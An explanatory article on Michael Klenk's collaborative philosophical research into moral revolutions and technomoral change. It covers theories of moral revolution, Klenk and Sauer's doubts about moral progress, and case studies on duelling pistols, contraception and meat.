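# Michael Klenk on technology and moral change

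## What is Klenk's part in research on technology and moral change?

Michael Klenk is a philosopher who has studied how societies' moral norms and values change and what part technology plays. Philosophers have long written about moral progress, but over roughly the last two decades some have studied moral change as history. They examine when and why it happened and who took part, and try to explain how practices that one generation defended came to seem indefensible to another. Klenk joined this work in 2018. He wrote most of his publications on the subject with co-authors, in one case eight of them, so a fair account has to distinguish his contributions from theirs.

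After a first degree in business administration and a master's in philosophy from University College London, Klenk worked as a management consultant in Munich until 2014, then took a doctorate in philosophy at Utrecht. In 2018 he became a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He went to Stanford and St Gallen on a fellowship, and was an assistant professor at Delft from 2020 to 2026. Since 2026 he has been professor of practical philosophy at the University of Technology Nuremberg. He works mainly on manipulation, autonomy and artificial intelligence, according to the university's page *Prof. Dr. Michael Klenk*. His group there wants to establish a "philosophy of influence", and the university's *Practical Philosophy* page lists a project on "deathbots", chatbots that imitate people who have died, among the group's work.

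Klenk described himself in an earlier 4TU profile, *Michael Klenk*, as working on the nature of morality, moral change and moral knowledge. Moral change has since become less central to his work, though he still lists "value change, moral change, moral progress, and technology" as one of four current topics.

### Moral change, technomoral change and value alignment

Moral change is a change in the moral attitudes, norms, values or practices of a person or a group. For example, the grandparents in a family might have smacked their children as a matter of course, while the parents did so with a bad conscience and the grandchildren think it plainly wrong. Such a change can happen without anyone planning it. A change in the opposite direction would also be moral change, since the term implies no approval. Philosophers speak of moral progress when they judge a change to be an improvement. Hopster,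 Arora and colleagues (2022) deliberately avoid that judgment in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, the largest joint paper in which Klenk took part. They define morality broadly and socially, as the practices, beliefs and institutions that show what a society regards as obligatory and valuable. A change in who may respectably work outside the home therefore counts as moral change, even if a narrower definition of morality would exclude it.

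Technomoral change is moral change in which technology plays a part. For example, as the modern bicycle began to replace the "high-wheeler", which had a huge front wheel, it challenged traditional ideas about the roles of men and women. Morality often shapes technology in turn. In their *Introduction* to a book on disruptive technologies, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023) mention voice assistants, many of which have female voices and respond politely to insults. Critics fear that this encourages misogyny and want designers to build the assistants differently.

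In AI research, value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values or intentions. Someone who asks an AI assistant to clear Friday afternoon wants it to move the routine meetings but keep the doctor's appointment, and an aligned assistant does so without a list of exceptions. Moral change matters for alignment because people's values may shift after developers have trained a system, and the system may then no longer suit them. Klenk says little about this problem in his papers on moral change, so the case for connecting the two rests mostly on other authors' work and on inference.

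### What earlier research left out

Other researchers studied technomoral change before Klenk and his colleagues wrote about it. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, with Marianne Boenink, Dirk Stemerding and others, had been studying since at least 2009 how technology and morality develop together and change each other. In 2010, Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding used scenarios about bionanotechnology experiments on human beings to anticipate how technology and morality might interact in that field. Ike Kamphof later examined privacy in home care that relies on technical devices.

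Hopster and colleagues found this literature narrow in two respects. First, most of its cases came from biomedicine, which is understandable because medical innovation is rapid and directly affects health and human enhancement. Farming, warfare, cooking, sanitation and communication had received much less attention, though they also depend on tools that affect what people perceive and do. Second, researchers tended to study small-scale changes, starting with an ordinary object such as the bicycle and tracing its effects on everyday habits and perceptions. They had barely considered whether technology could help overturn the morality of a whole society.

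Conversely, philosophers who wrote about moral revolutions, meaning radical moral changes across a group or society, discussed technology only occasionally. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) found this when they surveyed that work in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*. So there was little exchange between research on technology and research on moral revolutions.

Hopster and colleagues try to remedy this by reversing the order of inquiry. They begin with a large moral shift and then look for technology's part in it. They reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology fixes its culture and norms, and treat technology as one cause among many. Because they chose cases in which technology already seemed to matter, the cases can illustrate how technology contributes to a moral upheaval but cannot establish how often it does. They also set aside the influence of morality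 on technology, which was half of what Swierstra and others had studied.

### The Dutch programme and the European project

Much of this work came out of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that runs from 2020 to the end of 2029. In 2019 the Dutch education ministry awarded it €17.9 million through a scheme called Gravitation, which had never before funded a philosophy project, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. The universities of Twente, Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Wageningen lead the programme, and Leiden University and the University Medical Center Utrecht also take part. According to the University of Illinois, one of whose professors sits on the advisory board, the programme has a combined budget of €27 million and over sixty researchers.

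Philip Brey of Twente, who led the application, said its most important new idea was that "technology challenges and influences our basic concepts and basic values". For example, an ethicist may want to judge a new technology by whether it respects people's autonomy. If the technology has made it unclear what autonomy is, the ethicist has to clarify the concept first. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, three of the programme's research lines deal with human beings, nature and society, and a fourth combines their methods and covers what they mean for ethics and philosophy at large. The programme also aims to have philosophers and engineers work more closely together, so that ethicists can influence how a technology develops as well as assess it.

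The members of ESDiT call a technology socially disruptive if it challenges existing institutions, social practices, beliefs or ways of classifying things. Van de Poel and colleagues define social disruption as change that prevents important aspects of human society from continuing as before, and so creates disorder or upheaval. Their example of a technology that disrupted a classification is the mechanical ventilator. In the mid-twentieth century, ventilators made it possible for patients to have a beating heart but no brain activity and no response to anything. Doctors did not know whether to treat these patients as alive or dead, which directly affected organ transplantation. A medical committee answered the question by proposing a new concept, brain death.

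This differs from the "disruptive innovation" of business writers, in which a new product ruins established firms. Van de Poel and colleagues say the disruption usually comes from the wider systems in which technologies work rather than from a single device, as when contact-tracing apps and mass vaccination became part of how governments handled COVID-19. Their definition contains no measure of how much upheaval counts as disruption, so applying it takes a good deal of judgement.

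The European Research Council (ERC) funded a separate project at Delft from 2018 to 2023, under grant number 788321. Klenk held his first post at Delft in this project. It addressed a weakness in established methods for building values into technology. Designers decide which values a product should serve and shape it accordingly, but those values may change once the product is in use. *Design for changing values*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, gives the example of energy and transport systems that engineers designed before sustainability was a central value, and that societies now struggle to adapt. Values changed faster in social media. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) describes how people first saw Twitter and Facebook as aids to free speech, and how truth and the prevention of harm later became guiding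 values in decisions about which messages to allow.

The Delft researchers wanted a theory of such value change and strategies for designing systems that could cope with it. They studied energy systems, household robots and voice assistants, and built computer models to anticipate shifts in values. One of their questions is closely related to value alignment. Because AI systems can adapt, engineers might build one that tracks changes in a society's values by itself and adjusts its behaviour to them. CORDIS notes that this would raise further ethical questions.

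According to their funding notes, both 2022 papers, the survey and "Pistols", belong to ESDiT. "Pistols", but not the survey, also appears in the CORDIS list of publications from the Delft ERC project, presumably because that grant supported Steffen Steinert, one of its nine authors. The same list contains three other papers that Klenk co-wrote: *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress* (2021), with Hanno Sauer; "COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments" (2021), with Ibo van de Poel, a Delft professor who is also a co-applicant of ESDiT; and *Not a Good Fix* (2023), with van de Poel. It also contains a paper by Klenk alone on how technological artefacts embody moral values.

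Another CORDIS page also lists the survey, "Pistols" and the paper with Sauer among the publications of a further ERC project. This is probably grant 851043, which supported Charlie Blunden's work on both 2022 papers. Roughly, the papers on moral revolutions belong to ESDiT, and those on value change and moral experiments belong to the Delft ERC project.

### Who wrote what

The three works with the most authors all include notes on who did what, which help because the order of names doesn't reveal Klenk's share. He is seventh of nine on "Pistols", for instance, only because everyone after Hopster is listed alphabetically.

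His part was largest in the survey. The seven authors ranked themselves by level of contribution, with Klenk first, Elizabeth O'Neill of Eindhoven second and the other five joint third. Klenk prepared a first partial draft from group discussions and the others' written input, and O'Neill revised and expanded it. The others suggested changes, and Klenk and O'Neill then prepared the revised version together. It would still be a mistake to quote the survey simply as Klenk's theory of moral revolutions, because it mainly compares other philosophers' accounts and O'Neill evidently wrote a good part of it.

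Klenk had a more limited role in "Pistols". He "substantially contributed" to section 4, which O'Neill drafted and which draws general mechanisms from the paper's four case studies. His recorded contribution is therefore to the theory rather than to the historical cases behind it. Chirag Arora drafted the case study on duelling, Blunden the one on the plough, and "J.H." and Steinert those on contraception and meat. Lily Frank contributed substantially to the one on contraception. "J.H." also drafted the outline, the abstract and the section on the idea of a technomoral revolution, and oversaw the paper's completion. The initials are presumably those of Jeroen Hopster, the lead author, although Julia Hermann shares them. All nine authors edited and approved the whole text, and they stress that it grew out of joint reading and discussion.

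Klenk contributed least to the chapter on conceptual disruption in the ESDiT book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, edited by van de Poel, Frank and colleagues (2023). Hopster led the chapter and outlined its structure. Samuela Marchiori, Guido Löhr, Kevin Scharp and Brey drafted its sections, and Klenk and Björn Lundgren commented on the text and modified it. Klenk therefore put his name to the chapter's account of how technologies unsettle concepts, but he cannot be presumed to have originated it.

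The three papers Klenk wrote with a single co-author are more his own work. CORDIS lists him first on all three, and he was the corresponding author of *Not a Good Fix*.

In *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress* (2021), Klenk and Sauer asked whether people have enough control over their moral judgements for moral progress to happen in the way most theories suppose. In the COVID-19 paper, summarised in TU Delft's *M.B.O.T. Klenk*, Klenk and van de Poel considered what policymakers should do when they are unsure of both the facts and what is right. Klenk and colleagues asked what philosophers mean by a moral revolution and what they think causes one. Hopster and colleagues asked what technology contributes to radical moral change in a group. In *Not a Good Fix* (2023), Klenk and van de Poel tested whether a theory that derives value from the standards built into kinds of things can explain why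 values change and why people disagree about them. In the chapter on conceptual disruption, Hopster, Klenk and their co-authors asked what forms such disruption takes and how ethicists should respond to it.

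## What is a moral revolution, and what brings one about?

Klenk and six co-authors surveyed recent philosophical work on moral revolutions and found little agreement beyond the idea that these are radical changes in a group's morality. They started from publications they already knew, and in November 2021 they also searched two databases for titles and abstracts from 2001 to 2021 that contained phrases such as "moral revolution" or "revolutionary ethical". This left them with nine works by seven philosophers: Kwame Anthony Appiah, Robert Baker, Cecilie Eriksen (also a co-author of the survey), Philip Kitcher, Dan Lowe, Nigel Pleasants and Kenneth Walden. The search would have missed anyone who studied the same changes under another name, so the survey covers a small philosophical debate and leaves out most of what historians and sociologists know about large moral changes.

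### What most accounts share

Nearly all of these philosophers think that a moral revolution happens to a group. Lowe gives the most exact definition, which is that a large majority of a society or subculture adopts a general moral belief that a large majority used to reject. Baker thinks it is enough for the community's leaders to embrace the new morality. Only Walden clearly allows a single person to undergo a revolution. Several authors add that attitudes and behaviour must both change. If the people of a country came to think factory farming cruel but went on eating as before, they would not yet have had a moral revolution.

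The change must also be radical or fundamental, but the authors explain this differently. Baker looks for an inversion, in which something acceptable becomes deplorable or the other way round. Walden looks for a change in the framework behind people's moral thinking, such as their concepts or rules of inference. Allen Buchanan thinks the recognition of animals' moral standing was revolutionary because it changed people's view of which beings matter morally at all. Klenk and colleagues think philosophers still have to clarify what makes one change more radical than another.

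Most accounts also include some form of incommensurability, meaning that the old and the new morality lack a common measure. In Appiah's version, people look back at what they used to do and ask, "What were we thinking?" Kitcher suggests that people may have been unable to justify the new morality from their starting point. Baker makes the strongest claim, that the new morality has its own concepts and standards, which its supporters use to condemn the old one. As the survey points out, one of these can occur without the others. Someone may find her grandparents' behaviour baffling even though she shares all their moral concepts.

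### The analogy with scientific revolutions

The idea of incommensurability comes from the philosophy of science, above all Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions, which the philosopher John Danaher explains in *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020). Scientists usually work within a paradigm, a general way of seeing their subject, and do "normal science" by extending it and solving puzzles with it. Sometimes they meet anomalies, observations that the paradigm cannot easily explain. If anomalies mount up and someone offers an alternative, scientists may abandon the old paradigm for the new one, as astronomers did when they stopped placing the earth at the centre of the heavens. Words can change meaning in the process. The word "planet" had meant a wandering star, and came to mean a body that orbits the sun, as the earth does.

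Kathryn Parsons applied Kuhn's theory to morality in 1974, using the nineteenth-century women's movement in the United States as her main example. In 1978 Palmer and Schagrin objected that morality has no counterparts to the parts of a Kuhnian revolution, in which a paradigm runs into an anomaly, falls into crisis and gives way to another. Most recent authors use Kuhn's vocabulary without answering this objection. Pleasants, the exception, replies that Palmer and Schagrin had an outdated and overly strict idea of normal science, and that they looked for moral paradigms in the wrong place, among the shared research aims of professional ethicists. He finds them in the everyday moral practice of ordinary people, who mostly agree about what is right without having to discuss it.

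This reply works only if people agree to that extent, which is partly an empirical question. Klenk and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how much moral disagreement there is, and that nobody has said how much agreement "normal morality" requires. Danaher doubts another part of the analogy. Scientists can compare even radically different theories by how simple they are and how well they predict, and such common criteria may help to bring about the shift. He thinks this is particularly true of morality.

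### Revolution, reform and drift

Baker relies on the analogy more than anyone else, and uses it to distinguish three types of moral change, which Laurence McCullough explains in his review of Baker's *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*. In a moral revolution, dissidents set out to replace the underlying moral paradigm and succeed. In a moral reform, they aim only to change how a community interprets or enforces its norms, and leave the paradigm in place. In moral drift, outside forces change a community's morality without anyone intending it.

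Baker illustrates reform and drift with the treatment of children born outside marriage. In Britain, campaigners won legal protection for these children by presenting them as innocent victims, without attacking the ideal of female chastity behind the stigma. Baker calls this a reform. The United States had no such campaign. Divorce became common, contraception became available and attitudes to sex outside marriage changed, until the idea of illegitimacy no longer made much sense. This was drift, although Danaher reports that Baker thinks it changed morality more deeply than the British reform did, at least at first. A community can therefore replace a whole moral paradigm without a revolution, if nobody meant to replace it.

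Several other authors reject this condition. Eriksen thinks that unintended changes can be revolutionary, and Appiah does not present the end of foot-binding or duelling as something anyone planned. Baker, by contrast, counts the American campaign against duelling as a reform. The survey compares his definition of revolution to that of murder, which also includes intention. Readers can accept such a definition, but they can't then treat the importance of dissidents as something Baker found in the historical record.

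The authors also disagree about whether revolutions differ from other moral changes in kind or in degree. Baker and Pleasants think they differ in kind, since a change either stays within the existing paradigm or replaces it. Walden thinks they differ in how fundamental and pervasive the change is. Danaher gives a good reason to side with Walden when he points out that Baker never defines a moral paradigm. Baker treats the gay rights movement as a revolution because activists replaced a paradigm of deviance with one of personal freedom. But many activists argued that they were "born this way", which accepts the old assumption that sexuality ought to be natural, and the ideal of personal freedom was already centuries old. Someone could therefore call the same campaign a reform, and Baker has no rule for deciding which it was.

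Speed matters to Appiah, who calls a revolution "a large change in a small time". Baker thinks generations may pass between a new idea and a change in the community's behaviour, and Pleasants and Kitcher also describe slow revolutions. Klenk and colleagues suggest that these views can be partly reconciled, since people may challenge a moral code for decades and then change their behaviour quite suddenly.

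### How Americans came to condemn early abortion

One of Baker's cases shows how much depends on the choice of criteria. In the early nineteenth century, he argues, Americans regarded abortion as neither sinful nor criminal before quickening, when a woman first feels the fetus move. By the end of the century they saw it as homicide. According to an essay opposing abortion in the opinion journal Public Discourse, Baker attributes much of this change to the stethoscope, invented in 1816, which let doctors hear a fetal heartbeat before quickening. Microscopes helped embryologists study the fetus's development. Doctors came to see that development as continuous, so quickening no longer seemed to mark an important boundary.

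They then campaigned for a change in the law. The American Medical Association (AMA) began its crusade in 1857, led by the Boston physician Horatio Storer. In an 1866 essay that won an AMA prize, he accused women of "murdering their children by thousands", as *Origins of the Moral Argument Against Abortion* (2021) records. By the end of the century, every regular medical society supported a ban on early abortions, and every state had passed one or soon would.

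By Baker's criteria this was a revolution, because Storer and his allies intended to change the paradigm and a tolerated practice became a crime. The verdict is less certain under the other philosophers' definitions, though the survey does not attribute the following judgements to them, and they are only inferred from the definitions. Lowe would need evidence of what most Americans believed. Statutes and the resolutions of medical societies are poor evidence of that, and the AMA complained that even mothers thought the fetus was not alive until quickening. Appiah would also want to know whether women's behaviour changed with the law. Eriksen could call the change revolutionary without asking what Storer intended.

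The change also may not have been an inversion for everyone. Catholic canon law already penalised abortion before quickening, though differently from later abortion, and Pope Pius IX removed the distinction in 1869. For Catholics, then, the change looks more like the extension of an existing prohibition, which is closer to reform.

### What brings a moral revolution about

Klenk and colleagues find three models of how moral revolutions happen. In Appiah's model, honour drives them. People belong to groups such as gentlemen, workers or upper-class women, and each group has a code that determines who deserves respect. When members reinterpret the code, a practice that used to earn them respect may begin to lose them respect, and they give it up. In Baker's model, the revolution depends on dissidents who work to persuade others. These dissidents may have changed their own minds through moral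 reasoning, discussion or a sudden change in how they see a practice, and their motives are not simply material or political. The third model, which is less developed, would borrow from research on political and industrial revolutions and explain moral revolutions largely by economic, political and material conditions.

The abortion case fits the second and third models about equally well. Storer was clearly a dissident with a moral cause. But the historian Leslie Reagan, whom CNN cites in *The Surprising History of Abortion in the United States*, says the campaign came partly from doctors' desire for professional power and control over competing midwives and homeopaths. Women were also seeking admission to Harvard Medical School at the time, partly to work in obstetrics. If Reagan is right, the doctors' moral arguments also served their interests, and it is hard to say how much the arguments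 alone would have achieved.

Other authors give individuals a smaller role. Kitcher doubts that personal moral insight did much to end slavery, though he accepts that brave people can start a public debate by drawing attention to a problem the existing moral code cannot solve. Pleasants thinks a revolution may stall for lack of an alternative, so people who formulate an alternative can make the revolution possible. Walden counts art among the causes. The authors agree that rational argument never brings about a moral revolution by itself.

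Eriksen rejects the search for a general model of moral revolutions. She thinks they have different causes and unfold differently in different areas of life, and that researchers can at most identify which causes are likely to matter in a particular area, such as law or schooling. She may well be right, but the evidence is too thin to tell. Researchers keep returning to the same few cases, and each tends to choose the ones that suit their theory.

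These authors say little about technology, and only in relation to particular cases. Kitcher mentions in passing that it affected ideals of courage in ancient Greece, and Baker discusses the stethoscope and the microscope. Even in Baker's case, technology can only be part of the explanation. Ultrasound later showed doctors and parents far more of the fetus than a stethoscope could, yet American courts and doctors were by then moving towards a right to abortion. Similar information about the fetus evidently had different effects in the two periods. The essay in Public Discourse explains the move towards abortion rights by the rise of patient autonomy as the leading value in medical ethics.

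### Are moral revolutions improvements?

Pleasants thinks that a moral revolution is by definition progress, so a change for the worse would not count as one. People would then have to agree about abortion before they could agree on whether nineteenth-century Americans had a moral revolution over it. Baker avoids this problem by defining revolutions without reference to their value. He counts the adoption of Nazi medical ethics as a moral revolution and condemns it by a separate standard. He argues that the common goal of morality is to help people cooperate and to reduce conflict, and that the Nazi revolution did this badly. Baker's approach is more useful for historical research because it lets people study the causes of a change before they agree on its merits.

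Apart from the Nazi case, nearly all the examples in the literature are changes that the philosophers discussing them seem to welcome. Klenk and colleagues think that selection bias is likely and recommend a more systematic study of history. If philosophers study only revolutions they approve of, they cannot tell whether causes such as honour codes or brave dissidents tend to improve morality or merely change it.

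### Klenk and Sauer's doubt about moral progress

Klenk and Hanno Sauer approach progress from psychology. In *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress* they argue that the main theories of progress require people to control their moral judgements better than they can. By "full" moral progress they mean an improvement in both what people believe and what they do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. According to the two main kinds of theory, full moral progress requires people to make moral judgements that morally irrelevant features of their situation do not influence.
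2. Such features pervasively influence people's moral judgements.
3. People are unlikely to be able to remedy this.

Therefore, on these theories, full moral progress is unlikely.

The first premise covers end-point theories and functionalist theories. End-point theories measure progress by how close people have come to a goal, such as knowing the moral truth or caring about all beings that can suffer. To reach such a goal, people have to judge correctly, for example that a distant stranger matters as much as a neighbour. Functionalist theories hold that morality has a function and that progress means fulfilling it better. Kitcher thinks this function is to remedy failures of altruism. Klenk and Sauer argue that this kind of progress also requires good judgement. Human extinction would end failures of altruism too, so anyone who rejects that remedy has to appeal to some further value, such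 as that of human life, and people must then be able to judge correctly about that value.

Klenk and Sauer base their second premise on Klenk's review of 53 articles, which covered 36 situational factors and 11,575 experimental subjects. Most of the experiments used dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. In the best-known pair, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, but would not push a large man in front of it to save the five. People who consider the pushing case first are more likely to reject diverting the trolley as well. Stress, mood, time pressure and using a foreign language also affect the answers. The effects are small to medium. Klenk and Sauer do not need to decide which moral theory is true, because some of these factors lead people away from the right answer under any of them.

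The third premise rests partly on studies showing that professional philosophers are subject to the same order effects, even after training and deliberate efforts to avoid them. Some techniques reduce bias, but people must notice that they need them, want to use them and apply them properly, all of which takes the kind of control that people lack.

Klenk and Sauer admit that sacrificial dilemmas are only a small part of moral life and that people may judge differently outside the laboratory. People also managed to abolish slavery, presumably with no more control over their judgements than today's experimental subjects have. Klenk and Sauer accept that such improvements can happen without this control, though they think its absence makes them harder. They also stress that the influences on judgement are unsystematic, which makes it difficult for an individual to correct for them. In a large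 group, however, unsystematic errors may partly cancel out, whereas a shared prejudice would not. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about individual judgement than as a forecast for whole societies.

### Can people improve without better control?

In *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* (2025), Matilde Liberti looks for a way that moral progress could still be possible even if Klenk and Sauer are right about people's limited control. Liberti considers three ways moral progress might depend on epistemic progress, which here means forming more accurate moral judgements.

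Liberti thinks full moral progress is impossible if more accurate judgement is both necessary and sufficient for it, because people can manage faults such as gullibility and prejudice but cannot control them completely. If more accurate judgement is necessary but not sufficient, what is missing may be motivation. Someone may know that a policy is discriminatory and still support it, and strengthening that person's motivation might then do more good than improving their judgement. Liberti finds this idea promising, but it does not fully answer Klenk and Sauer, because in their experiments the situation changes what people judge to be right, before they decide whether to act on it.

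Liberti, drawing on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, prefers a third possibility, that moral progress does not depend on better judgement at all. In Murdoch's best-known example, a mother-in-law thinks her son's wife unrefined and childish, but suspects that she herself is being snobbish and jealous. She looks again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. On Liberti's reading, she improves morally by ceasing to attend to herself, which Murdoch calls "un-selfing", and this improvement, rather than control of her biases, enables her to see accurately.

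Liberti's conclusion that moral progress is necessary and sufficient for epistemic progress has a logical problem. If it is true, the two always occur together, so epistemic progress is after all necessary for moral progress. Her view makes better sense as a claim about which of them explains the other. Her view also lacks evidence, since she cites no experiment in which people who attended lovingly to others were less affected by stress or mood. She mentions another solution that Sauer himself proposed in 2023, letting institutions make up for the weaknesses of individual judgement. That seems better suited to changes across a whole society.

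### Does moral reasoning cause progress at all?

The dispute over control matters less if moral reasoning contributes little to progress. Rehren and survey co-author Blunden (2024) conclude in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that nobody knows whether it does. They examine the claim that reasoning causes progress directly, by changing the minds of many individuals. They leave aside the possibility that a few people reason their way to a new view and others adopt it out of conformity or respect for the first group's prestige.

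Their main example is Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory of "consistency reasoning". People notice that they judge two similar cases differently, dislike the inconsistency and revise one of the judgements. As evidence, Kumar and Campbell cite experiments on order effects with trolley cases, including some that Klenk and Sauer also use. Klenk and Sauer attribute these effects to an irrelevant factor, whereas Kumar and Campbell see them as a sign that people are reasoning. Someone who has just refused to push the man may see no relevant difference when asked about diverting the trolley, and refuse again. Rehren and Blunden point out that psychologists have other explanations for the effect and that the experiments did not test for consistency reasoning. The effect is also small. In one study the average answer moved by half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than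 coming to think slavery wrong. Small changes might add up over time, but no study has followed people for long enough to find out.

Historical cases do not settle the question either. Kumar and Campbell argue that people learned more about groups they had excluded and then reasoned their way to greater equality. To show this, they would need evidence that the same people who learned the facts later changed their moral views. People may instead become more tolerant first, then seek out members of other groups and learn about them. Growing prosperity might also explain both changes, by giving people more time to learn about others and more reason to feel secure. Even if learning the facts did change people's moral views, it may have done so through sympathy or guilt rather than reasoning.

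Rehren and Blunden think that experiments could test consistency reasoning directly, but that the historical argument is "at least for the moment, dead", because nobody recorded the necessary data. They direct this criticism at theories of moral reasoning, but it should also worry anyone who explains a moral revolution by honour, dissidents or a new technology, since those explanations rest on historical cases too.

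## How can a technology change a society's morality?

Hopster and colleagues also use historical cases to work out how technology can contribute to a radical change in morality. They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in the morally significant practices of a group or society in which technology plays a noteworthy role. This definition doesn't require the change to be intended or quick, which lets them avoid taking sides between rival definitions of a moral revolution. They leave "noteworthy" open, so a technology may be one of several forces driving the change, or it may only make the change possible, trigger it or help it past a tipping point.

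They selected four cases from different periods and areas of life. Appiah had already described the end of duelling in Britain as a moral revolution, but had neglected the weapons. Contraception was a natural choice because people already speak of a sexual revolution. The treatment of farm animals is still changing, whereas farmers adopted the plough so long ago that its effects have had many centuries to appear. In each case they retell other scholars' findings and interpret them philosophically, without claiming new historical discoveries.

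### How pistols may have helped to end duelling

A gentleman in early modern Britain who had been insulted or accused of theft could defend his honour by challenging the other man to a duel. By the mid-nineteenth century this custom had died out there. Appiah's explanation is partly that the middle class had taken up duelling, which cost it its prestige. Hopster and colleagues add the pistol to this explanation, which then runs as follows:

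1. Duellists at first fought with swords. Aristocrats generally owned swords and had learned to fence in their youth, while most other people had not.
2. Over the eighteenth century pistols replaced swords, partly because people thought them fairer.
3. A pistol took little training, so businessmen and tradesmen could now fight duels too.
4. Aristocrats valued duelling because it was exclusive. Once tradesmen did it, it no longer marked a man's rank.
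5. It then lost its attraction for the middle class as well, and people came to see it as vulgar or comical.

Most of the details about weapons come from the historian Robert Shoemaker. His paper *The taming of the duel* (2002) provides good evidence for the third step. For example, when a Captain Jasper challenged Joseph Brice in a coffeehouse, Brice replied that he "did not wear a sword nor understand it", and they fought with pistols. But Shoemaker rejects the explanation as a whole. He studied surviving accounts of duels in and around London (236 of them, according to the historian Corfield in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*). The share of middle-class duellists rose somewhat during the eighteenth century, but the great majority still came from the nobility, the gentry and the military. Apart from complaints in *The Times*, Shoemaker found little sign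 that the social character of duelling had changed.

He also denies that technology explains why duels became less deadly. More than a fifth of the men in his sample of sword duels died, and the risk of death fell to about a third of that after duelists switched to pistols. But pistols were becoming more accurate. Duels became safer because gentlemen adopted rules that limited how they used their weapons. They frowned on taking careful aim, discouraged sights and rifled barrels, and usually stopped after one or two shots. Sword fights had also become slightly less lethal before pistols replaced them. Shoemaker attributes these changes to a growing dislike of violence and a new ideal of the polite, self-controlled gentleman, who could also defend his reputation in court or in the newspapers.

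Hopster and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they disagree with Shoemaker, but reply that his own figures show a rise in the proportion of duellists who were not gentlemen. This reply is weak, since a small group can grow without making a custom any less exclusive. They could have argued that aristocrats reacted to the impression that tradesmen were duelling, however many actually were, and the complaints in *The Times* offer some support for this. Shoemaker's later figures stop at 1800, so they can't show who fought in the last decades of the custom.

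The timing is also a problem. Pistols were the usual weapon by the late eighteenth century, but duelling was still flourishing in 1800 and lasted about another fifty years. Shoemaker suggests that safer duels may even have helped it survive. The immediate causes he lists for its end include changes in libel law and the army's refusal to pay pensions to the widows of officers who died in duels. He also thinks that gentlemen adopted pistols partly to reduce bloodshed. If so, a change in morality helped to bring in the technology, and Hopster and colleagues set aside influence in that direction. Pistols probably did open duelling to more people, but it is doubtful that this did much to end it.

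### Affordances and the values in artefacts

The argument about pistols depends on the idea of an affordance, a relation between an object, a user and a situation that makes certain actions likely. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. Similarly, a sword afforded duelling to a trained aristocrat but hardly to a grocer, while a pistol afforded it to both. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term, and Klenk applied it to the ethics of technology in his single-authored 2021 paper on artefacts and moral values.

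Klenk asked whether an artefact itself can be good or bad, or only its uses. Van de Poel and Peter Kroes had argued that an artefact embodies a value if it can promote that value because its designers intended it to. A sea dyke embodies safety, since engineers built it to protect people from floods. A bread knife may contribute to someone's health, but nobody designed it for that purpose, so it does not embody health.

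Klenk has two objections to this account. First, people often cannot tell what the designers intended. A wooden part may be there because wood is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and a manufacturer who copies the product exactly may have different intentions from its inventor. Second, the account implies that the values in an artefact can never change, because the designers' intentions lie in the past. But people constantly find new uses for things, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

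Klenk therefore proposes that an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives certain people an ability under certain conditions (an affordance), and there is reason to respond to that ability positively or negatively. An AK-47 embodies a negative value because it enables people to kill easily. It makes its owner likely to succeed if he tries to kill, though it does not make him likely to kill. A rifle that nobody fires still has this affordance, so its value does not depend on use. The value can change if people's abilities, their circumstances or the values themselves change.

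Klenk notes that a spoon also affords killing, citing a comic film in which a murder by spoon takes years. To avoid treating spoons as weapons, he would ask how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are. He admits that he sees little hope of defining "normal" without relying on norms or practical interests. This is a particular problem for using his account to explain moral change, because technologies often alter what is normal. A tradesman with a duelling pistol was unusual at first but might later have been ordinary, even though the pistol had not changed. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* avoids the problem because it borrows only the idea of an affordance and does not try to decide which values a pistol embodies.

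### Contraception and sexual morality

In the early 1960s, when the pill became available, about 30 million people worldwide used some form of contraception, including condoms and sterilisation. By the mid-1990s about 900 million did. Meanwhile many Western societies abandoned the view that sex belongs only in marriage and is chiefly for having children. The share of Americans who thought that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s.

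Hopster and colleagues regard contraception as an enabling technology, without which this change would have been difficult. It removed a practical reason for the old rules by separating sex from reproduction. It also weakened a traditional argument against homosexuality, that sex is legitimate only if it could produce children. Activists used the technology deliberately. Margaret Sanger, who founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. In the 1950s, her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick funded the research that led to the pill.

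The figures show that the two changes happened in the same period, but not that one caused the other. The count of users covers the whole world, while the opinion polls cover only the United States. Scholars also point to growing individualism and women's entry into paid work as causes, and an earlier sexual revolution took place in the 1920s, decades before the pill. Comparing places or groups that gained access to the pill at different times would be more useful. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, use the pill as a case study for a different explanation, in which a technology makes people unsure what is right and so leads them to reconsider their morality. The two explanations are compatible, since new options may well cause this uncertainty.

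### Meat and its substitutes

Attitudes to animals in the West have changed a great deal since Descartes described them as automatons. According to survey results that Hopster and colleagues cite, more than 62% of Americans think animals should have some protection or rights, and nearly a third think they should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s.

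Technology has contributed to both trends. Activists secretly film inside factory farms and spread the footage on social media, so people see suffering they would otherwise never have encountered. But antibiotics, vaccines and the discovery of vitamins made factory farming possible, and industrial methods moved the animals out of public view. Farms also use cameras and sensors to monitor their premises, which helps them keep the suffering hidden.

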